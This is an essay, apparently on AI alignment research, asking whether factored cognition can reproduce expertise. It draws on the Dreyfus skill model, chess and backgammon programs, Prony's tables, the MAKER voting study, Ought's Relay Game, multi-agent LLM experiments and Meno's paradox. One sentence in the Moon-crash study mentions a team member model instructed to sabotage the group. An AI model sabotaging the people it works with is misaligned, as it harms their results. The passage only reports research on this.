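Feigenbaum found that experts would accept a rule he proposed and then add that, once you had seen enough patients or rocks, "it isn't true after all". He feared that knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases". Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus replied that expertise consists of these special cases. They argued that experts pressed for rules recall the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use, so a program built from those rules is competent at best.

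The Dreyfus brothers' example was Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts), which he began in 1947 with rules from expert players. It once beat a state champion, who then beat it in six games by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. He blamed the experts for not knowing enough about their own thinking. The program's record fits both his explanation, that experts have rules they can't report, and the brothers' explanation, that those rules don't exist, since the program would lack the rules in either case.

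The brothers also wrongly predicted that programs based on rules and search would never match the best people in such fields. In 1997 Deep Blue, a program that searched enormous numbers of possible continuations, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. This counts as reproducing his performance even if he chose his moves differently. Expert intuition can also fall short of the best possible play. Gobet and Chassy describe a study of endgames with a king and queen against a king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary. World-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as perfect play required.

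### Chunks and search

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed with the Dreyfuses that experts recognise situations quickly after long practice, but explained this differently. In his theory, chess players learn many familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and link each to a possible move. A certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king, for instance, might suggest sacrificing a bishop. The player then searches ahead from the few moves that come to mind.

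If Simon is right, an expert's intuition is a long list of conditions and actions, which people could in principle write down. The Dreyfus brothers cite estimates that a strong chess player can distinguish 50,000 to 100,000 types of position. At one a minute, dictating 50,000 would take over 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The player would also have to recall each one, and Simon's theory does not imply that they could.

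Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that a chess position contains several chunks, each suggesting a different move, and that Simon did not explain how a player chooses among them. Gobet and Chassy try to fill this gap with templates, which are larger patterns that capture more of the position. In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus also objected that the main evidence for chunks came from players who rebuilt positions after seeing them for a few seconds, and that rebuilding a position is not the same skill as choosing a move. Simon and his co-author William Chase had only speculated, on two pages of a 65-page paper, that chunks might explain play as well.

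A study cited in Chudnoff's *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise* (2019) raises a problem for the Dreyfus brothers' claim that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases. Experts sorted physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, while novices sorted them by superficial features such as a sloping plane, so the experts' first impressions were more abstract. But Chudnoff compares these impressions to the sense a radiologist has, before scanning an X-ray's details, that it is abnormal. An expert can apparently recognise an abstract principle without working through a rule to find it.

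### How much do experts think?

Stuart Dreyfus wrote that an expert in a normal situation "does not even think." Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, compares this claim with recordings that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot made of strong chess players thinking aloud. Every player searched ahead, even in a position ordinary enough to remind several of them of ones they knew.

Gobet was replying to *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, in which Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) denied that the model ever excluded search. They said it claimed only that experts do not solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". Gobet has the stronger case here, because de Groot's recordings include a normal position. With this qualification, the model's defenders could also dismiss any contrary evidence by calling a situation abnormal whenever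 an expert stops to think.

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) say that experts in an unfamiliar situation fall back on rules, as beginners do. In a familiar one, experts may still deliberate by testing their first impression, for instance by focusing on details that seemed unimportant. Rousse and Dreyfus apply this to the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading his crew uphill through tall grass with the flames gaining on them. He stopped, set fire to the grass and told the men to lie down in the burnt patch. They thought he had gone mad. Dodge survived in the ashes, but 13 of the men died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that he suddenly saw the grass as a means of escape, though this is their reconstruction. Dodge could easily state the instruction, but he had no time to give the men a reason to trust it.

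In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Barbara Montero (2018) argues that players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. Her evidence includes players' own reports and two small studies, so it is open to the same doubts about self-report as the Dreyfus brothers' phenomenology. In *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, Montero and Evans (2011) argue that even the intuitive part of chess is rational. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet (2012) takes them to mean that players can justify their intuitive moves. He considers both their view and Dreyfus's too extreme, and argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

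Being able to justify a move does not show that the justification produced it, but the justification may still help someone check the move. The Dreyfus brothers complain that courts ignore a ballistics expert who says only that he has seen thousands of bullets and is certain which gun fired this one. He has to discuss individual marks instead, which they think he has no special expertise in doing. But jurors can examine the marks, not his certainty. They could also consider how often he has been right, which would give them a reason to trust him even without an explanation of how he knows.

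Many philosophers now prefer hybrid accounts, which Ivy (2023) reviews in *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action*. In one version, experts act automatically, think through any problem they meet, and then return to acting automatically. Ivy believes a single action can also be both automatic and intelligent. He cites a study in which professional cricket batsmen did better than novices even with as little as 80 milliseconds to react, which is too short for conscious thought. They adjusted to the ball in ways that reflected what they knew about batting. Dreyfus could accept that result, since his expert also responds flexibly without deliberating. The remaining disagreement is partly over whether to call such a response thinking.

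### Has anyone measured the stages?

The stages have much less support than the general idea that practice makes skill more intuitive. Gobet and Chassy call the stages poorly documented. The best direct evidence comes from Patricia Benner's research on nurses, which used group interviews, observation and personal histories. People can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, so assigning a whole person to one stage may make little sense. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that learners move back and forth between stages, and have added a sixth stage, mastery, for experts who push beyond what normally works. The 1980 report had used the word for moments of complete absorption.

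The Dreyfus brothers matched their later stages to chess ranks, calling a class A player competent, a master proficient and a grandmaster expert. But players' ratings rise gradually, and a rank reflects results rather than how the player chooses moves. To show that the stages are real, researchers would have to follow learners over time and find that the way they make decisions changes at particular points. Until then, the five stages are more useful as a description of what may change with practice than as a scale for measuring a person's skill.

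### Skill without stated rules in a machine

Neural networks that learn from experience fit the brothers' picture of expertise well. *System 0* describes a method called temporal difference learning, which the computer scientist Gerald Tesauro used in a backgammon program. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and after the opponent's reply puts it at 58%. The error in its first estimate is

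reward received + new estimate − old estimate = 0 + 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08

The reward is zero because the game isn't over. The program then adjusts its connections so that it rates the first position slightly higher, perhaps at 51%, and becomes more likely to choose moves that lead to similar ones. It learned this way by playing against itself until it was as good as the best human players in the world, although nobody had given it rules of strategy.

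Stuart Dreyfus thinks the human brain learns skills in a similar way, with the chemical dopamine signalling the error. He cites a study in which people practised a simplified form of Japanese chess for 15 weeks. As they trained, brain areas associated with learned skills became more active when they chose moves quickly. This result fits his theory, but brain activity alone does not show what the brain is computing.

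In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the brothers thought that neural networks might master isolated fields such as chess, but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. They retold a legend about a network trained to spot tanks among trees that had instead learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Networks still sometimes learn the wrong feature. But Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail", and the success of large language models, which are neural networks, has since proved him wrong.

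The strongest game programs also use deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AlphaZero and the Brain* (Bodenstein, 2020) describes AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, as combining fast intuition with deliberate search. Its network proposes promising moves and evaluates positions, and the search explores how play might continue. This resembles Gobet's account of human players more than Dreyfus's.

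These programs show that a skill can exist without stated rules and without a human body or a lifetime among people. Engineers can transfer the skill perfectly by copying the network's numbers to another computer. A network can also answer questions within a tree of written questions, taking a description of a position and returning a move. This adds the skill to the tree, but nobody can check the network's step by reading it.

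## Whether many novices following rules can match one expert

A backgammon network plays at an expert level although no single unit in it knows anything about backgammon. People might likewise combine many workers who each know little into a system that performs like an expert. The Dreyfus brothers wrote about individual learners, but a critic could turn their five-stage model against factored cognition as follows:

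1. Workers who see only a short text have to follow context-free rules, like the novice driver who changes gear at a set speed.
2. Experts in familiar situations do not follow rules.
3. Therefore no number of these workers amounts to an expert.

Both premises are open to doubt. A limited-context worker may know the subject well, and Gobet's evidence suggests that experts calculate more than the brothers thought. Even if both are true, they give reason to doubt only that expertise can be passed on. The novices' combined answers could still be as good as the expert's.

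The brothers' favourite model of expertise provides a counterexample. A small backgammon network might have 80 units that each read 200 numbers describing the position. Each unit multiplies every number by a stored weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula. Evaluating one position would take about 16,000 multiplications. A thousand clerks who each did one multiplication a minute would need about a quarter of an hour, plus some time for adding up. They would reach the same judgment as the network by following context-free rules, without needing to know that the sums were about backgammon.

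The clerks could do this only because someone gave them the weights, which no expert player could have supplied. This suggests a weaker argument that survives the objection. If experts do not use rules, they cannot hand over rules that match their own performance. Somebody else has to find a procedure, divide it into steps the workers can manage, and keep their mistakes from ruining the result. Novices should then do well when someone already has a good procedure and badly when they have to find one themselves.

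### When someone has the procedure

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. The revolutionaries were introducing the metric system and wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which made the old trigonometric tables inconvenient. By his own later account, Prony came across Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

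Gaspard de Prony computed his tables of logarithms and sines by the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences rise by 2 each time. A clerk who cannot multiply can therefore find the next square by adding 2 to 7, which makes 9, and then adding 9 to 16. Logarithms and sines do not follow such a simple pattern, but taking differences repeatedly gives values that barely change over a short stretch of the table. Five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, worked out the formulas. A second group, who knew calculus, computed starting values and differences, then checked the sheets that everyone else had completed using only addition and subtraction.

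Prony later wrote that he had employed between 150 and 200 of these human computers, but staff lists suggest there were probably never more than 20 or 25 at once. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande reported in 1795 that 15 of them produced 600 results a day. The computers did every calculation twice as a check, and by about the middle of 1796 they had filled 17 large volumes, each in two copies. According to a story from the 1820s, some were hairdressers who had lost their jobs when the Revolution changed hairstyles, though if the story is true, there may have been only two or three of them.

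Charles Babbage argued in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that dividing up work lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires. In a chapter reissued as *On the Division of Mental Labour* (2010), he wrote that the division of labour works "with equal success" for mental operations. Prony's project supports this for calculation, but it still needed the mathematicians, and the human computers could not have replaced them by doing more sums.

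Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided work much more finely. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their system, MAKER, made a fresh call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call supplied the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, which went into the next call.

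Even a very reliable worker would fail at a task this long without some way to correct errors. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting every step right is effectively zero. MAKER therefore asked for the same step repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, and makes its errors independently, the right answer wins the vote with probability

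pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. With *p* at 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. They also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced them. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

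Voting helps only when workers are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose one worker in ten recognises a patient's slight pallor as a warning, and the others all write "nothing alarming". If an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, the right answer would win about once in 730 attempts. Requiring a larger lead would make it even less likely to win. The workers would need different training or a better question.

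Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER the strategy from the start, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight that produces one. Language models often produce the same strategy without being given one, so the plan was not hard to find in this case. In a preliminary experiment, models also split up the multiplication of large numbers without being told how, with promising results, but schoolchildren already learn a good way to do this. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided finely enough, or whether finding a way to divide them would take too much computing.

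### When the workers have to find it

In the Relay Game, which Ought ran from September to November 2018, the players had to find the plan as well as carry it out. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. The first player read the problem and spent ten minutes writing notes and code. The next player, who had seen none of this work before, continued from the notes and code, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

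The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The result is less damning than it sounds, because each problem received an average of only 72 minutes, or about seven turns. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five players, and many of the others hardly received a fair attempt.

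The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a single problem. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code set the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there by the last player's turn. Finding it in ten minutes was difficult because a player had to understand both the problem and a large program. In the Towers of Hanoi, MAKER could have several workers vote on each move because each worker was given everything needed to get it right. Voting on one line of a program, by contrast, helps only if the voters know what that line must do for the rest of the program to work.

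One player recalled doing best when a predecessor had left a clear next step. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. At other times the player opened a ten-page document of attempts with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn reading. Some players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. The players were starting to learn how to divide the work, a skill that inexperienced teams lack.

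Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay, since it had not rigorously compared relays with people working alone. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said that the problems, the teams or the software might explain the result. The game also tested a chain rather than a tree, and nobody had to write self-contained questions. Buck Shlegeris, who had suggested the game, thought of a harder task for any such arrangement. He doubted that any number of copies of himself, working for ten minutes each, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation software. He admitted that the example might be unfair, since he would need a long time to do it alone.

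A much larger crowd did better against the world's leading chess player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against the "World Team", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft, which hosted the Kasparov game, recruited four young players as analysts, set up a discussion forum and allowed a day for each move.

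The World Team owed much of its strength to one of the analysts, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. On the tenth move she found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She also kept a written tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the forum, so people did not have to repeat one another's work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 18th, the other three analysts all preferred a different move, but the voters chose hers, which the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found, by 43% to 35%.

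The game shows how much a crowd can achieve when it shares its reasoning in writing. It is poor evidence that novices can match an expert, because the World Team lost, even though grandmasters and chess programs contributed and the voters could choose a good move without having to find it themselves. Krush also remembered the game from one day to the next for four months, which a limited-context worker could not do.

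### Teams that have to pool what they know

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ran more controlled tests on teams of language models by adapting the "hidden profile" tasks that psychologists use to study groups. In one task, four agents decide whether people should escape to a hill, through a tunnel to a town, or over a bridge to a city. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by putting these facts together, while the facts they all share make the hill look like the worst choice.

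Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

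The models could usually combine the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right only 3.7% of the time, but 92.6% when every agent had to state everything it knew in the first round. Under a milder rule, where each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, the groups got 80% right. So the same workers can do very badly or fairly well depending on the procedure someone gives them.

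A rule to report everything would be harder to follow on a hospital ward, where a patient's records contain far more than four workers can fit into short replies. Li and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.

Sharing what each member knows may also not be enough when the answer takes a lot of joint calculation. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents who each held part of the data found suitable ways to communicate but failed to turn what they exchanged into correct answers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that teams tend to do better than a single agent on tasks with separable parts, but can do worse when the steps depend closely on one another.

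A team might also contain an expert and fail to use it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four models to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One model had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when this expert was identified to the others, the team's ranking contained about 82% more error than the expert's own. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated spacesuits, and another model proposed moving the unit halfway up the ranking as a compromise. Larger teams diluted the expert's view further. But compromising also protected teams against a member instructed to sabotage them.

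These Moon teams used small models that were already old in 2026, and results on harder benchmarks were more mixed. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the best member on each separate question, a comparison that assumes someone always knew whom to ask. Teams given no hint about expertise did slightly worse than the best single model overall on four benchmarks and much worse on a fifth, a set of mathematics problems. Teams beat that model on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers told them which model was strongest on each question, which is itself valuable expertise.

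### Ramanujan and his continued fractions

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is the standard example of an expert whose work seems impossible to divide. In a passage that Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes people like Ramanujan as hard cases for factored cognition. When asked how he had solved a difficult problem, Ramanujan would say that the answer had to be a continued fraction and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him. Shah says this seems to need "magic flashes of intuition". It is hard to see how HCH could produce such a flash if it is built from copies of an ordinary person.

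The story concerns a puzzle about a street with *n* houses, numbered from 1, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right.

1. The numbers to the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2.
2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2.
3. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

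The last line is a Pell equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions). The first four solutions for (*n*, *x*) are (1, 1), (8, 6), (49, 35), and (288, 204). Only the last fits a street of this size, so the answer is house 204 out of 288.

An experienced mathematician could spot the Pell equation within a minute and would immediately think of continued fractions, which were one of Ramanujan's favourite subjects. In a similar story, G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729, and Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. He had written this down in a notebook years earlier. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks from before Ramanujan went to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

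This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but not easy to replace. Clerks could solve the street puzzle without any insight by trying all 451 possible lengths and checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. This works because the list of candidates is short, whereas most of Ramanujan's theorems did not come from a short list. Other mathematicians have since confirmed most of his claims by explicit reasoning, but that does not show that explicit reasoning would have led anyone to them.

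A tree of workers might instead study how someone like Ramanujan thinks and then reason the same way. Christiano has assumed that HCH could understand the knowledge in any computation using a small multiple of the resources needed to run it. A critic replied that the resources needed might grow much faster than that, because the workers would have to untangle a convoluted process and perhaps develop new theories to explain why it works, such as a theory of how to judge whether an unproved statement is likely to be true.

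The backgammon clerks can use the network's skill by doing 16,000 multiplications per position, but explaining why its weights produce good moves could take researchers years. If the clerks ran the network without that explanation, people could read every line of their work but nobody would understand the judgment it led to.

### The step that a worker cannot split

Harth does not accept that intuition is a special way of thinking. He points out that people multiply 8 by 5, picture a hammer or run to where a ball will land without observing how their brains do it. They call it intuition only when a result impresses them and they cannot explain it afterwards. Someone might feel sure a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. They would cite the proof, although it had nothing to do with why they first believed the conjecture.

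On this view, every tree ends in a step that the worker cannot split. In HCH, that step is whatever Hugh does in his head once he has the answers to his subquestions. Harth calls the abilities Hugh uses for this step "primitives". They can be as small as adding two digits, which was enough for Prony's clerks, or as large as a chess master's sense that a position is promising.

If a task needs primitives that the workers lack, one could try to use the tree to help them form new ones. Harth thinks this usually takes talent and perhaps thousands of hours of experience, far more than either HCH or a debate between AI systems allows one person. The alternative is to build the tree from copies of an expert, but its success would then be no evidence that novices could do the same.

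## Meno's paradox and questions about concepts the asker lacks

A worker in a tree who cannot answer a question has to write subquestions, but it is not obvious how anyone can ask about something they don't know. The best-known version of this problem is in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 380 BC. Meno, a young nobleman from Thessaly, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught, and Socrates replies that he doesn't even know what virtue is. Meno offers several definitions, and Socrates finds fault with each. When Socrates suggests they keep looking together, Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he will know when he has found it.

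Socrates restates this as a dilemma. With Meno's question about recognition included, the argument runs:

1. Either you know what a thing is or you do not.
2. If you know what it is, you cannot inquire into it, because there is nothing left to find out.
3. If you do not know what it is, you cannot inquire into it, because you do not know what to look for and would not recognise it if you found it.
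4. So you cannot inquire into anything.

People inquire into things all the time, so at least one premise is false. In Marshall's interview *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox*, the philosopher Gail Fine points out that you can know who John is and still try to find out where he is, which is a simple counterexample to premise 2.

Premise 3 is the one that threatens a tree of questions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Possibility of Inquiry*, a review of Fine's book on the paradox, explains that she finds two objections in what Meno says. The targeting objection is that an ignorant person has nothing to aim at, and a worker faces it when writing a subquestion. The recognition objection is that an ignorant person cannot tell when they have succeeded, and a worker faces it when the reply arrives. People often have only one of these problems. For example, a patient can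 ask a doctor a clear question but be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

### Doubling a square

To show that inquiry is possible, Socrates questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

The boy confidently says 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy works out that its area is 16. He then tries 3 feet, which gives 9, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates thinks this is progress, because the boy will now want to find out.

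Socrates then joins four copies of the original square into a larger square of 16 square feet. He draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a copy in half, leaving 2 square feet inside the tilted square, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8 square feet. Its sides are as long as the original square's diagonal.

That side is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no fraction equals it exactly, so the boy could not have given the answer as a number he knew. Socrates tells him that if he would rather not calculate, he can point to the line. A worker who communicates only in writing can't point and needs a word for the line. The boy doesn't have that word until the end, when Socrates tells him that learned people call the line a diagonal.

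Socrates also draws the line himself, and the boy mostly agrees with him. Because Socrates knows the answer, he can choose useful questions and judge the replies. A reviewer of Dominic Scott's book on the dialogue asks in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review how this can answer Meno, who wanted to know how an inquirer who lacks knowledge can discover something. The same objection applies to citing the episode in support of factored cognition, where the person writing the question doesn't know the answer. Even if an expert is available to answer, the worker has to choose the questions and judge the replies while knowing as little as the boy did.

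The boy's two mistakes are better evidence that people can inquire without knowing. He could not find the right line, but with some prompting he could multiply 4 by 4 and 3 by 3 and see that neither makes 8. Workers who knew no geometry could continue in the same way, finding that a side of 2.5 feet is too short, since it gives 6.25, and 2.9 is too long, since it gives 8.41. They could calculate the length as precisely as anyone wanted without thinking of a diagonal. But they would have to start again for a square of a different size, whereas someone with the concept can double any square by drawing one line.

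### What an ignorant asker can start from

Socrates explains the boy's success as recollection. He says the soul is immortal and learned everything before this life, so the boy is only remembering. Scott's more modest interpretation is that the boy can follow a proof because he has standards for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The reviewer objects that learning from a teacher requires the same ability. Socrates also says the boy's new opinions are like a dream. He thinks the boy would come to know the answer properly if people often asked him the same questions in different forms, but a worker who forgets each task never gets that repetition.

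Fine replies that premise 3 treats not knowing something as having no idea about it at all. Most people who don't know what virtue is still correctly believe that it is good and that certain people have it, and they can start inquiring from those beliefs. The boy likewise relies on his belief that a square has four equal sides. Fine thinks that even roughly accurate beliefs may be enough. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this was the main point of Plato's reply, because Meno seems to have distinguished knowledge from correct belief before he met Socrates. Even if the reviewer is right about Plato, Fine's reply is still a good answer to the paradox.

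A few true beliefs may let someone identify a thing by description. "The side of a square of 8 square feet" picks out exactly one length, and the boy understands the phrase without knowing the length. Someone who can't even describe the thing can ask a deferential question, which lets the expert determine what it is about. "What do you look at first in a baby like this?" refers to whatever the nurse looks at first, and the asker doesn't need to know whether that is the chart, the skin or the belly. Militello's interviewers did something similar when they asked nurses what they had noticed at each point in an incident.

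Deferential questions cannot bring out facts whose importance the expert does not recognize. The expert also answers in her own vocabulary. A nurse might answer that she checks for "visible loops", which are loops of swollen bowel that show through the skin of the belly. An asker who doesn't know what loops are can't use this answer, even though it is correct.

Polanyi thought that inquirers rely on something they cannot describe at all. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* quoted in Rekveld's *more Meno*, he says that to see a problem is to have an inkling of how things we do not yet understand fit together. He argues that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could know a problem or look for its solution. Since people do solve problems, he concludes, they must know important things that they cannot put into words. Mars Hill Audio says this tacit foreknowledge includes a sense of getting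 closer to the solution.

*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) argues that Polanyi's version of the paradox is easily answered without tacit knowing. This seems right for many problems. The boy, for example, had an explicit test, an area of 8 square feet, and needed no intimation to apply it. Polanyi has a better case when scientists decide which problem is worth years of work, since they often cannot say what they expect to find. Workers in a tree of questions also have to choose which subquestions to pursue, and a written test for the final answer may not help them choose.

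### When the question needs a missing concept

Different kinds of ignorance call for different remedies. A worker who knows that a patient's temperature matters, but not what it is, can ask for the chart. Another worker knows what temperature is but never thinks to ask for the patient's, perhaps because they think they already know it. Columbus, for example, believed he knew how far Japan was from the Canary Islands, but the true distance was almost five times his estimate. A prompt or a checklist would help a worker who doesn't think to ask, but not one who lacks a concept needed to ask the question.

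In *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, Wilholt (2020) takes the Columbus example from the history of ignorance and adds an imaginary follower of Aristotle's physics. This man has read in Aristotle that a mayfly has four legs, a mistake he could easily discover if he took an interest in mayflies. But he cannot sensibly ask what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because he believes they move in circles by nature and may have no suitable concept of force. Wilholt calls this second kind of ignorance "thoroughly opaque ignorance", in which a person's beliefs and concepts prevent them from framing a question or from seeing that it has an answer.

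People can also easily ask a question without having the concepts needed to understand its answer. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier asked why Mercury's orbit slowly shifts. He thought an undiscovered planet might be responsible, but the correct explanation required general relativity, which did not exist yet. He could not have understood the right answer if someone had sent it to him in one sentence.

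Lacking a concept can limit what someone is able to ask to different degrees. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn distinguishes questions we can't ask in any form from questions we can only approach by asking a clumsy, related one. The Aristotelian could at least ask why the planets move as they do, and someone who knew modern physics might see what he needed to hear. In *Incomplete Ignorance*, Haas and Vogt (2020) argue that inquirers have "proleptic concepts" that are enough to let them ask. The term recalls the preconceptions that the Stoics and Epicureans thought people must grasp before they can inquire.

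Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, measured how much people ask when material is too hard for them. They had 60 students who knew nothing about computers learn a text editor called NED. Half the students had first practised three commands in a similar program. Within each half, some read an easy manual and the others a technical one. All the students said their thoughts and questions aloud, and nobody answered them. The table gives the average number of points on which each group asked for clarification.

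| | Easy manual | Technical manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Trained students | 5.9 | 15.3 |

Novices asked many more questions than trained students about the easy manual and somewhat fewer about the technical one. The second difference was small compared with the variation between students, but Miyake and Norman found it statistically significant after adjusting for how many questions each student had asked about an unfamiliar board game.

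The novices who read the technical manual did ask questions, though, and the transcripts include "Is NED a person?" and "What is the buffer?" Anyone who has seen a word can ask what it means, even if they would never have thought of the concept themselves. Miyake and Norman counted questions but did not test whether the answers would have helped, so the novices may have asked many unproductive questions.

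### Getting the concept from the answers

A worker can therefore acquire a missing concept in stages. The answer to a deferential question contains an unfamiliar word, the worker asks what it means, and the definition contains other words to ask about. This process ends only if the definitions eventually use words the worker already understands.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defines shape as the only thing that always accompanies colour, and Meno asks what Socrates would tell someone who didn't know what colour was. Socrates agrees that, in a conversation between friends, an answer should use only terms the questioner accepts. He checks that Meno understands "end", "surface" and "solid", then defines a shape as the limit of a solid. When Meno later explains virtue as acquiring good things justly, Socrates objects that justice is part of virtue, so they would have to ask again what virtue is.

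Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a conceptual system richer than the one they already have. If he is right, definitions can only combine concepts that the learner already has. But Socrates' definition of shape does only that, and it would still be useful to someone who had never thought of shapes that way. Much technical vocabulary may be teachable in the same way.

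People also don't need a new concept to start looking for it. Wilholt points out that physicists before Einstein could understand the question of when two events in different places are simultaneous. Einstein took such questions seriously and so ran into difficulties that led him to change the concepts themselves. He could then ask questions that nobody could ask before. He later recalled that he was sixteen when he first imagined chasing a beam of light, about ten years before he published his theory. If workers each spent ten minutes on the problem in turn, they would have to write down every half-formed doubt for the next person, who might not see why it was worth keeping.

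### Forty definitions in ten minutes

Even clear definitions take time to read. Suppose an answer contains a technical term at the end of a chain of 40 definitions, each 300 words long and each using terms from the earlier ones. A worker who reads 240 words a minute would need 50 minutes to read all 12,000 words. In ten minutes, they could read eight definitions but would have no time left to use them. Under the 400-character limit that Ought came to prefer, they could not finish reading even one.

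Learning usually takes longer than reading. Miyake and Norman's trained students needed 25 to 50 minutes to learn three commands, with a simplified manual, a computer to practise on and an experimenter on hand to help.

A student who learns the 40 concepts can use them for years, while workers who forget them have to reread the definitions for every question. If 1,000 subquestions used the last term in the chain, the workers would spend over 800 hours reading definitions. Choosing workers who already know most of the subject would take much less time. Someone who lacks only the last four concepts can read about them in five minutes and spend the other five on the question.

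Summaries save some time. If someone cut each definition to 50 words, the whole chain would take a little over eight minutes to read, which leaves less than two for the question. A summary works best when the worker needs a single result. The boy could double any square without the proof if someone told him that the square on its diagonal has twice the area. But a summary leaves out conditions and exceptions. To know which of them matter to the question, its writer has to understand both the chain and the question, which the worker couldn't do in ten minutes.

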